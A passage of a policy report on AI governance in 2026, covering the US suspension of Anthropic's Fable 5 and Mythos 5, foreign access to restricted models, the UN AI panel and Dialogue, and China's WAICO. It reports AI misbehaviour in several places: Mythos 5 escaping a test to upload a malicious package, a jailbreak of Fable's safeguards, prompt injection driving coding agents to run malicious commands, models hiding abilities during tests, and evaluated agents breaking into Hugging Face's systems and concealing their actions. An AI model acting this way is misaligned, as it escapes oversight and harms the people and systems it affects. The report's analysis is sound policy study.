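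Having a data centre nearby does not necessarily reduce dependence on foreign companies. Yurieva cites the large AI campus that Microsoft and Nscale are building in Sines, Portugal, as an example of European infrastructure under non-European ownership. A company may also suspend a customer without any order from its own government. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the European Union had imposed sanctions on Nayara. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

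The last stage is easy to overlook because it involves no great power. Even a short interruption can do harm if a ministry has dismissed the staff who used to answer nurses' questions. A state without technical staff to assess a model may not notice when an update makes its advice worse, let alone be able to replace the model.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest case of a government withdrawing a model came in June 2026. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and shared it with selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. It then publicly released Fable 5, which used the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

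At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an American export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The ban also applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

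Officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus disagreed, arguing that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

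Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with additional safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure its "alignment" with American interests. Foreign users were not involved in the talks between the government and Anthropic.

European politicians had long feared such a "kill switch", and Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's commissioner for technology, called the suspension "another wake-up call". The immediate damage was fairly small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* correctly predicted that access would return, partly because the ban also locked out foreign staff whom American laboratories needed. This should give other countries little reassurance, because an order that barred only foreign customers would harm the laboratories less,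 so a government could keep it in force for longer.

The suspension also undermined the administration's export programme. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) compares the suspension with the revelations of American surveillance in 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary. The revelations led foreign customers to look for alternatives, and the distrust outlasted the reforms that followed. Kerry reports that 46 countries were already publicly funding about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, which aim to bring the technology under national control.

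Such projects can reduce dependence, but no country controls every part of the supply chain. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes full independence as unachievable for Europe. It predicts that European governments will move national-security data to domestic systems first and leave much commercial work on American ones.

### American closed models and Chinese open weights

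Chinese open-weight models are the most obvious alternative. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cybersecurity tasks and found that they performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that chooses an open-weight model therefore gives up some capability, but perhaps not enough to matter for translation or routine paperwork.

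| | American closed model | Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A fee for use, with no need to own chips | Usually free to download, but the user pays for chips, electricity and staff |
| Control | The developer sets the safeguards and can change the model | The user can adapt the model, including its safeguards |
| Revocability | The developer or its government can end access at once | Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, though later versions may be closed |
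| Security | Data normally go to the supplier, which also repairs faults | Data can stay at home, but the user has to protect the system and look for faults |
| Misuse | The developer can monitor and block users | The developer can do almost nothing after release |

Whether it saves money to run a model on one's own server depends on how heavily it is used. A clinic that asks a few hundred questions a day would waste money on a server, but a tax office that processes millions of documents might save money by running an open-weight model. Just Security notes that Chinese developers have an advantage in cheaper models that need less compute. Many small states, however, have few people who can keep a self-hosted model running.

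Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. This helps prevent misuse, but a hospital abroad may not be allowed to send patient records on those terms. A downloaded model avoids the problem only if the hospital runs it on its own machines. If the hospital uses a Chinese company's online service instead, that company receives the data and, like an American one, can end access.

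Open weights do not remove political influence. Chinese authorities vet models for ideological alignment before release, and the models refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Users can retrain a model to answer if they know what to look for. The Trump administration has its own view of what counts as "ideological bias" in models and wants American open-weight models to become global standards, so choosing between open and closed models is not simply choosing between China and the United States.

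Both open-weight and closed models tend to have weaker safeguards in languages with little digital text, which matters most in the Global South. A university in Tanzania could retrain an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests in Swahili, but criminals could remove those safeguards. With a closed model, the university would have to persuade a foreign company to do the work for a small market, although the improvement would then protect every user.

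A public service may be safest using a closed model where it performs better and keeping a tested open-weight model ready as a substitute. This costs more than choosing one supplier, but it would have kept the advice line for nurses running in June 2026, even if the ministry had built the line on Fable.

### Governments that obtained restricted models

Open weights are a poorer substitute for models such as Mythos, which are valuable because they are better than what attackers have. Hardly any foreign government could use Mythos at first. In April 2026, Anthropic initially gave access to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations. The Decoder reported that, of eight European cybersecurity agencies POLITICO contacted, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

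In June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos, on condition that they met security requirements (MLex, *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries*, 2026). Business Today (2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, names 14 countries, including India, Japan and South Korea but none in Africa or Latin America. Most of the new users it names were companies, such as Samsung, but they also included NATO.

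| Government or agency | Access in 2026 | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Mythos preview in April, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release, but not Mythos 5.1 | Voluntary testing |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September, but not Mythos 5.1 | Defensive use only for Mythos |
| Japan | A promise of Mythos in May | Agreed after a meeting with the US Treasury secretary |

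The evidence for the Japanese case is thin. PixelMind AI's *Japan's Megabanks Get Anthropic's Claude Mythos After US Treasury Brokers Sovereign Access*, citing Japan Today, reports that Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama expected access within two weeks. Her expectation does not establish whether or when the government could use the model.

The European Union waited longest for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access but not yet provided it, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the two sides still had to agree on security, including how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems while European officials used the model. Testing began in September, five months after the model was announced. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of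 releasing it.

By then the Commission had more leverage, because the AI Act's obligations for the most capable models had become enforceable on 2 August and the Commission had said it would seek access if necessary. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that nobody has said whether this pressure produced the agreement. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA still did not receive the newest version, Mythos 5.1.

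Britain had more testing experience and closer ties to the companies, but no legal right to their models. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, although comparable American organisations got access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called this a "worrying precedent". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more cases like it, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

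Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute. In October the White House reversed a decision to block British testing, according to press reports summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). So even Britain, one of America's closest allies and home to one of the world's best-equipped testing institutes, lost and regained access within weeks.

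### The security case for restriction

The American government has a serious argument for caution. Attackers can use the same models as defenders to find software flaws, and a limited release gives software companies time to repair their products first. In the British institute's tests, the Mythos preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos 5 later reached the open internet during a badly configured test and uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Helberg said Washington was managing releases carefully so that "friends and partners" would not suffer attacks.

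Countries without access also gain something from this approach. Project Glasswing's partners include Apple and Microsoft, whose software is used worldwide, and the programme's early results included more than 10,000 critical flaws. When Microsoft fixes one, a bank in Nairobi that installs the update is safer too.

But attackers can examine the bank's own payment software or a hospital's old records system, even if nobody in the programme ever does. In June, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts made a related argument in an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions on Fable and Mythos. According to the German Marshall Fund, leading critics said the order had weakened collective defence and pushed allies away.

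The strength of this reply depends on how long a restricted model stays ahead of models that anyone can download. If the gap is several years, a slow release may protect more people than it exposes. On the British institute's cybersecurity tasks, the gap was four to seven months. It may be longer in this case, since the German Marshall Fund does not expect Chinese models to match Mythos 5 soon. Even so, a delay as long as ENISA's five-month wait for Mythos could use up much of the time defenders have to prepare.

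A more selective policy would give foreign defenders early access under strict conditions. ENISA's agreement, which allows only defensive use, is one example. The European Commission also planned to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026. Every additional user makes theft or misuse somewhat more likely, so Washington and the companies have reason to insist on security checks. Governments with few specialists have the most trouble passing those checks and repairing their systems after an attack.

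## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2024–2026

When Britain and the European Union sought access to restricted models, they could bargain with a well-equipped testing institute or a large market. Most governments have neither, but at the United Nations they at least have the same formal standing as the United States and China. Since 2024, UN members have created two bodies to deal with AI. The UN Scientific Panel assesses the evidence, and the UN Global Dialogue brings governments together once a year to discuss it. The United States objects to both, although neither can make rules.

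### From two resolutions to one mandate

The United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. The American text, of 21 March, promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The Chinese text, of 1 July, was about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. Such resolutions are only recommendations, so neither government gave up much by leading one, but both were then willing to deal with civilian AI at the UN.

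On 22 September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital cooperation. In it, member states decided to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, as *Governing AI for Humanity* had recommended that month. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations on the details, and on 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI.

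One contentious point was what governments should try to agree on by 2027. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, compares successive drafts. The June 2025 draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and the July draft for negotiations on a declaration. The final text provides only for consultations to reach "common understandings", which could take a much looser form. Developing countries also compromised. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the UN, but had not given up its demand for capacity-building.

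The United States let the resolution pass, although that same morning it broke consensus on another text by calling a vote and casting the only vote against it. Its opposition became open a month later, when the UN launched the Dialogue in New York. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes the United States as alone in pushing back.

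On 12 February 2026 the Assembly voted on Secretary-General António Guterres's list of panel members, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The UN reported that the list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Russia and China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, whom it accused of close links with state institutions.

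### How the panel works

Guterres said the panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three UN bodies, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The United States and China each have two, the maximum, while eight members come from African countries. One co-chair must be from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

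Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments or employers. They publish an annual report, add shorter briefs when they see a need, and answer to the General Assembly up to twice a year. Governments do not approve the text. The members decided what went into the first report, and each broadly agreed with it, though not necessarily on every point.

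Their mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can report, for example, that outsiders have no reliable way to check a company's safety tests, but they are not supposed to tell governments to require such checks by law. According to Brookings, the co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

A more serious limit is that the panel depends on what others choose to disclose. Its task is to synthesise existing research, and resolution 79/325 does not entitle it to inspect a model, question a company's staff or demand unpublished test results. Companies hold much of the evidence on frontier models, so the panel may learn of a danger only when a developer or government institute discloses it, or after an accident.

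Like the Dialogue, the panel gets no new money from the UN's regular budget. The resolution invites governments, companies and foundations to contribute, as long as they do so publicly. This makes the panel's independence harder to defend. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A tie to a donor does not prove that anyone softened a finding, and the panel's conclusions about company testing are unflattering. The resolution requires members to disclose their conflicts of interest but does not require anyone to publish those disclosures, though publishing them would help.

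Political independence is a separate problem. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, argues that scientists need freedom from political influence, while governments need assessments that take account of political realities. In his view, panels that fail to balance the two lose their authority. In February, Britain asked the panel's members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. Governments could then judge the panel's work by its methods instead of its members' nationalities.

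### The July 2026 findings

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. The report focuses on an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but AI develops so quickly that they could miss their chance while they wait for it. Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

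The United Nations panel found that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. Government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The tests are also becoming less useful. A model's training data may have included the answers, or the model may score so close to 100% that the test cannot distinguish it from a better one. Models that recognise a test could also hide dangerous abilities during it. Researchers can respond by keeping questions private and watching models carry out realistic tasks. They can also examine models' internal workings and monitor them after release, but for closed models both require the developer's cooperation.

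The panel called AI agents a "step change" for governance because they can browse the web, run programs and direct other agents instead of only producing text. In one set of tests, attackers hid instructions in documents and code and got popular coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. A ministry that lets such an agent read outside files takes on this risk even if it has never built a model. Adding a human reviewer at the end does not automatically solve the problem. The panel thought people should concentrate on tasks with high uncertainty, difficult ethical judgments or results that software cannot check. It also wrote that rules on liability and incident reporting need to identify who controls an agent, which comes close to recommending policy.

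In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel said the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

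The capacity to act on such findings is very unequal. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved people's sight because a care network already existed to treat the patients it identified. The same software would achieve much less in a country without one. Fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy, according to figures the panel took from the UN's trade and development agency.

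Even the evidence comes mostly from rich, English-speaking countries. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The results from these two rich countries differ so much that a labour ministry in Senegal can't safely rely on either.

The panel admits other gaps. Researchers know little about the risks that arise when many agents interact, and have few good methods for judging how independently an agent can act. Governments and companies already use dozens of kinds of governance instruments, from laws to voluntary codes, but rarely measure whether they work. A government choosing between a licensing law and a code of conduct would therefore find little help in the report. The panel plans separate briefs on child safety, the environment and how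 well these instruments work.

### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports 163 country delegations, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants in all. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports over 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. On either count, most of the 118 countries that had joined none of the earlier initiatives must have attended.

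Six months of consultations had already exposed a division over priorities. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups, such as companies, researchers and civil society organizations, put safety first. The difference is understandable, because a government that cannot run or test AI models has little use for detailed safety standards until it has people who can apply them.

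Governments were divided over human rights. EJIL: Talk! points out that the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI "grounded in international human rights law". Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 and China in February, so the blocs are less uniform than their joint statements suggest. The European Union also wanted a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom in regulation. The United States sent working-level officials, who emphasised adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

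China had said at the February vote that it wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. This position was close to the Group of 77's and allowed China to side with developing countries without discussing limits on its own laboratories.

Some developing countries questioned whether they should copy the leading powers. Gabon's digital minister, Marc-Alexandre Doumba, said that rich countries could not sustain their present approach to AI and that poorer ones could not even aspire to it, according to a UN transcript. He expected more from smaller systems adapted to local languages and conditions.

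Participants also discussed a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing forums instead of replacing them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) compares it to the UN's climate panel, aviation agency and health agency. The aviation comparison is generous, since that agency audits its members and the Dialogue does not. A looser arrangement could still be useful. If one group of countries developed a good test for deepfakes, for instance, others could adopt it without joining the group.

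Costa Rica proposed achieving "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House suggests this could consist of shared terminology, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways of testing models in several languages. Suppose a company in Nairobi sells software that helps clinics read X-rays and wants to expand to Chile and Vietnam. With common documentation, it could prepare one file on the software's training data, error rates and known failures, and each regulator could add its own questions. Compatible incident reports would also let Chile's regulator learn quickly if the software had missed tuberculosis in Kenya.

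Chatham House considers these steps technical and "not overtly political". That description fits a reporting form better than it fits risk categories. Once a regulator classifies a product as high-risk, its developer may have to pay for extra tests, so companies and their governments will argue over the categories. Starting with the forms and terminology would be easier.

The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary on 8 September. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists four areas of "emerging convergence", each of which leaves a difficult question open.

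| Emerging convergence | Question still open |
|---|---|
| AI can support development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access | Which risks would justify delaying or restricting a system? |
| Divides in computing, data, skills and institutions require sustained investment | Who will pay, and how much? |
| Developers and governments should protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout an AI system's life | What must a government do when a system violates those rights? |
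| Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to meet | May the UN do more than host meetings? |

### The American objection

The United States firmly opposes the panel and the Dialogue. In February its representative called them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. US diplomat Lauren Lovelace said Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the selection of the panel had not been transparent.

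Kratsios added an economic argument at the New Delhi summit a week later. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying "We totally reject global governance of AI" and arguing that bureaucracy and centralised control would prevent people from benefiting from AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he wanted governance to stay local and serve national interests, and that he urged other countries to build "sovereign" AI on American technology. The administration prefers to work with like-minded nations.

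Nobody asked Washington to cede any authority. The panel cannot prescribe policy, and the Dialogue's written result is a summary by its two co-chairs, so the United States could ignore both without breaking an obligation. The demand for local control also sounds different abroad, because the American government was the central authority that cut off foreign users when Fable 5 disappeared in June 2026.

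The complaint about how members were selected has more substance. The resolution required a public call for candidates and published criteria. But Guterres drew up a single list and the Assembly voted on it as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against the Russian member without voting against the other 39.

The United States also has reason to take non-binding texts seriously. The OECD's voluntary AI principles became a baseline for national strategies, and governments could likewise incorporate a UN text into laws or purchasing rules. Early drafts of resolution 79/325 provided for a broader text of this kind. But if Washington fears that authoritarian governments will shape it, sending only working-level officials to the Dialogue seems unlikely to prevent that.

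### Universality and the lowest common denominator

The UN's legitimacy comes from including everyone, but the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that this also makes it harder to agree on anything substantial. The drafts of resolution 79/325 are good evidence, since governments reduced a planned resolution to a declaration and then to "common understandings". The Geneva summary is also very general, although the co-chairs wrote it and did not need every government's approval.

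How much universal membership matters depends on how many states a task needs. It suits shared monitoring, because governments can report incidents in the same format even if they disagree about almost everything else. It is much less suited to setting a limit on frontier training, since including all 193 members would slow negotiations without making the United States or China more likely to comply.

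If the United States and China struck a bargain with too few precautions for everyone else, other countries would still need somewhere to object. The Dialogue lets them do so in public but gives them no vote on the bargain. At a meeting Brookings organised in July, several participants called Geneva the first genuine opportunity for Global South governments to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. Participants also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models.

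The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarises a February meeting at which diplomats warned against duplicating other forums and said the Dialogue's credibility would depend on concrete results, even small ones. According to *EJIL: Talk!*, such results are most likely on access to AI, which fits the UN's development work and came up repeatedly in the Geneva statements.

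### Paying for access

In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres proposed a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion. It would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and what he called "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries. He said the target was "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN News, 2026).

The sum is also less than half the cost of the hardware in xAI's Colossus cluster. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among 118 countries, each would get about $25 million. At Colossus's cost per chip, that would buy roughly 700 chips, with nothing left for electricity or staff. A country could use them to adapt and run open-weight models for its schools or clinics, but not to train a frontier model. The money would probably achieve more if neighbouring countries shared a data centre, or if the fund spent more of it on training people.

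By early December 2026 there was no sign of a major pledge to the $3 billion fund. In July the United Nations panel still described it as a proposal that "may help". A 2025 UN report on paying for AI capacity distinguishes between funding, such as grants, which countries do not repay, and financing, which also includes loans. The fund would be much less attractive to a heavily indebted state if it were mostly loans. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement by an organisation of developing countries, called for both financing and measurable progress.

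UN agencies already run many smaller programmes. In Geneva, a UNESCO official counted 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, according to the transcript in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Only 87 of them involved more than one UN body. The agencies launched an improved online catalogue so that governments could find courses, fellowships and advisers more easily. The catalogue helps a small ministry that does not know which agency to ask, but it does not provide more chips. The UN could also make its existing money go further by combining programmes that teach the same skills in the same country.

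### What the New York session is asked to deliver

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams, the UN ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Jihoon Cha, the UN ambassador of South Korea, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The panel will present its next annual report at the meeting.

The co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors, who only had to summarise what others said. Resolution 79/325 requires them to consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". It does not define these understandings or specify how detailed they should be, so a list repeating the four convergences would technically satisfy it. An agreed format for incident reports, with a start date, would give governments something to put into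 practice.

Whatever governments agree will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide then whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue on their present terms. Guterres will have left office by then. Chatham House notes that his successor alone cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the Assembly created it, but could give it less priority.

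## China's World AI Cooperation Organization, 2025–2026

Nine days after the UN's first AI Dialogue closed in Geneva, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to create a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and will host. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing. Supporters say WAICO will give developing countries a vote and practical help with AI, while critics expect it to spread Chinese technology and Chinese ideas about governing AI. By December 2026, it had done too little to show whether either side was right.

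### From the 2023 initiative to the treaty

In October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, President Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, traces WAICO to two of the initiative's principles. These are that states should respect each other's sovereignty when they deploy AI, and that they should develop AI as a global public good under the UN. The first principle suits the Chinese government, which censors its country's models, and also appeals to governments that dislike being told how to regulate.

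China then gathered support through a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, which it set up after its 2024 General Assembly resolution and chairs with Zambia. The group's eighty members are countries and UN bodies, according to Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment.

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point action plan and proposed WAICO at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as a possible international public good that also brings unprecedented risks. The plan covers safety, data standards, computing infrastructure and sustainable development, and calls the UN the "main channel" for governance. The proposal for WAICO was much vaguer. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter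 Western Dominance*, senior Chinese diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines.

A year later, capacity-building had replaced drafting guidelines as the first task. The Xinhua report *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026) lists it first, followed by matching countries that need AI services with suppliers, and then supporting the UN's work. China may have adjusted the plan to its audience, since governments had also ranked capacity-building first in the consultations for the Geneva Dialogue.

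The 29 founding countries, including China, signed on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the ministry counted 38 founding members.

That number refers to signatures. China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature voted to do so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, and by early December there was no sign of a second. 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, reported that the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still spoke of getting the organisation into operation.

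### What the founding text requires

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. Its aims are to make human-centred AI available to all, widen cooperation, narrow the AI divide and address AI's risks together. It covers only civilian AI. WAICO's functions include training, joint research, open-source development and the alignment of members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

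WAICO will have two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Every member sits on the Council, which elects a chairperson, taking geographical balance into account. The Council can also create working groups and admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer, so a cautious government could attend without joining.

Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The Union has ten classes plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's ability to pay. WAICO can earn money from projects and accept it from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort its aims. How strictly the Council applies that condition will matter, because a Chinese AI company could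 be both a donor and a supplier.

A member's clearest duty under the text is to pay its contribution. It can leave on a year's notice but still owes any unpaid amount. Magliveras describes no obligation to test models, report incidents, admit inspectors or slow down training runs. China presents this as an advantage. According to 孙 and 周, joining does not affect a country's cooperation with others or put unnecessary limits on its AI development. These terms also apply to China, so WAICO does nothing to restrain it in an AI race.

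Magliveras thinks WAICO could add to its members' obligations by adopting legally binding principles or guidelines, without negotiating another treaty. How the Council votes would then matter a great deal to a government that had joined for the training courses.

### How few votes can decide

The Council needs a quorum of two-thirds of all members and tries to decide by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 29 members, two-thirds is 19.3, so at least 20 must attend. If exactly 20 attend, two-thirds is 13.3, so at least 14 must vote in favour. The table applies the same steps to other membership sizes, assuming nobody abstains.

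| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, 13 votes for 29 members and one vote for three. He seems to have rounded down, but 13 out of 20 is 65% and one out of two is 50%, both less than two-thirds. His figures would be correct if one member present abstained and the Council, like the General Assembly, did not count abstentions as votes. Two-thirds of 19 is 12.7, so 13 votes would then be enough. More abstentions would lower the number further.

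China has one vote and no veto. In a full Council of 38, any 13 members could block a proposal, and 26 could pass one over China's objection. But if enough members miss a meeting, 18 votes could commit the absent governments to a programme that most members never supported.

The number of ratifications matters because the first three countries to ratify would be the whole organisation for a time. They could elect the chairperson, adopt the rules of procedure and financial regulations, and set the scale of contributions. China has already ratified and would need only one of the other two to agree to decide all of this. The remaining 35 signatories would inherit rules they had not voted on, and could probably change them only with two-thirds of the votes. A signatory worried about Chinese control therefore has a reason to ratify early instead of waiting.

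### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC lists the 37 countries that had signed by the end of July: 16 in Asia (where it places Russia), 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. According to a Chinese estimate, they account for nearly half of the world's land and population, though China makes up a large part of both. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) counts all the original 29 signatories as Global South countries, a label that fits Russia, Belarus and Serbia poorly. Only about a quarter of African states had signed, and Nigeria and Egypt were not among them.

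Kazakhstan has been among WAICO's warmest supporters. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev attended the launch and said the organization could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan also belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition. Belonging to both lets it work with either side, which is sensible for a country that lies between Russia and China and wants American chips.

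Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs to sign the agreement, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). This choice suggests that Jakarta sees WAICO mainly as a source of investment and skills. An Asian diplomat quoted by Reuters said China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through capacity-building (TNW, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Basu also points to a political affinity, naming Indonesia and India among the democracies that use internet shutdowns and content blocking. China's emphasis on state control of information may therefore trouble some elected governments less than Western critics assume.

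Brazil, the largest of the Latin American founders, had been a partner country at the G7 summit in France a month earlier, so signing in Shanghai did not mean choosing a side. Brazil also belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that issued its own statement on AI governance in 2025. Magliveras notes a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS. The membership only partly supports this, because India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS and had not signed by the end of July.

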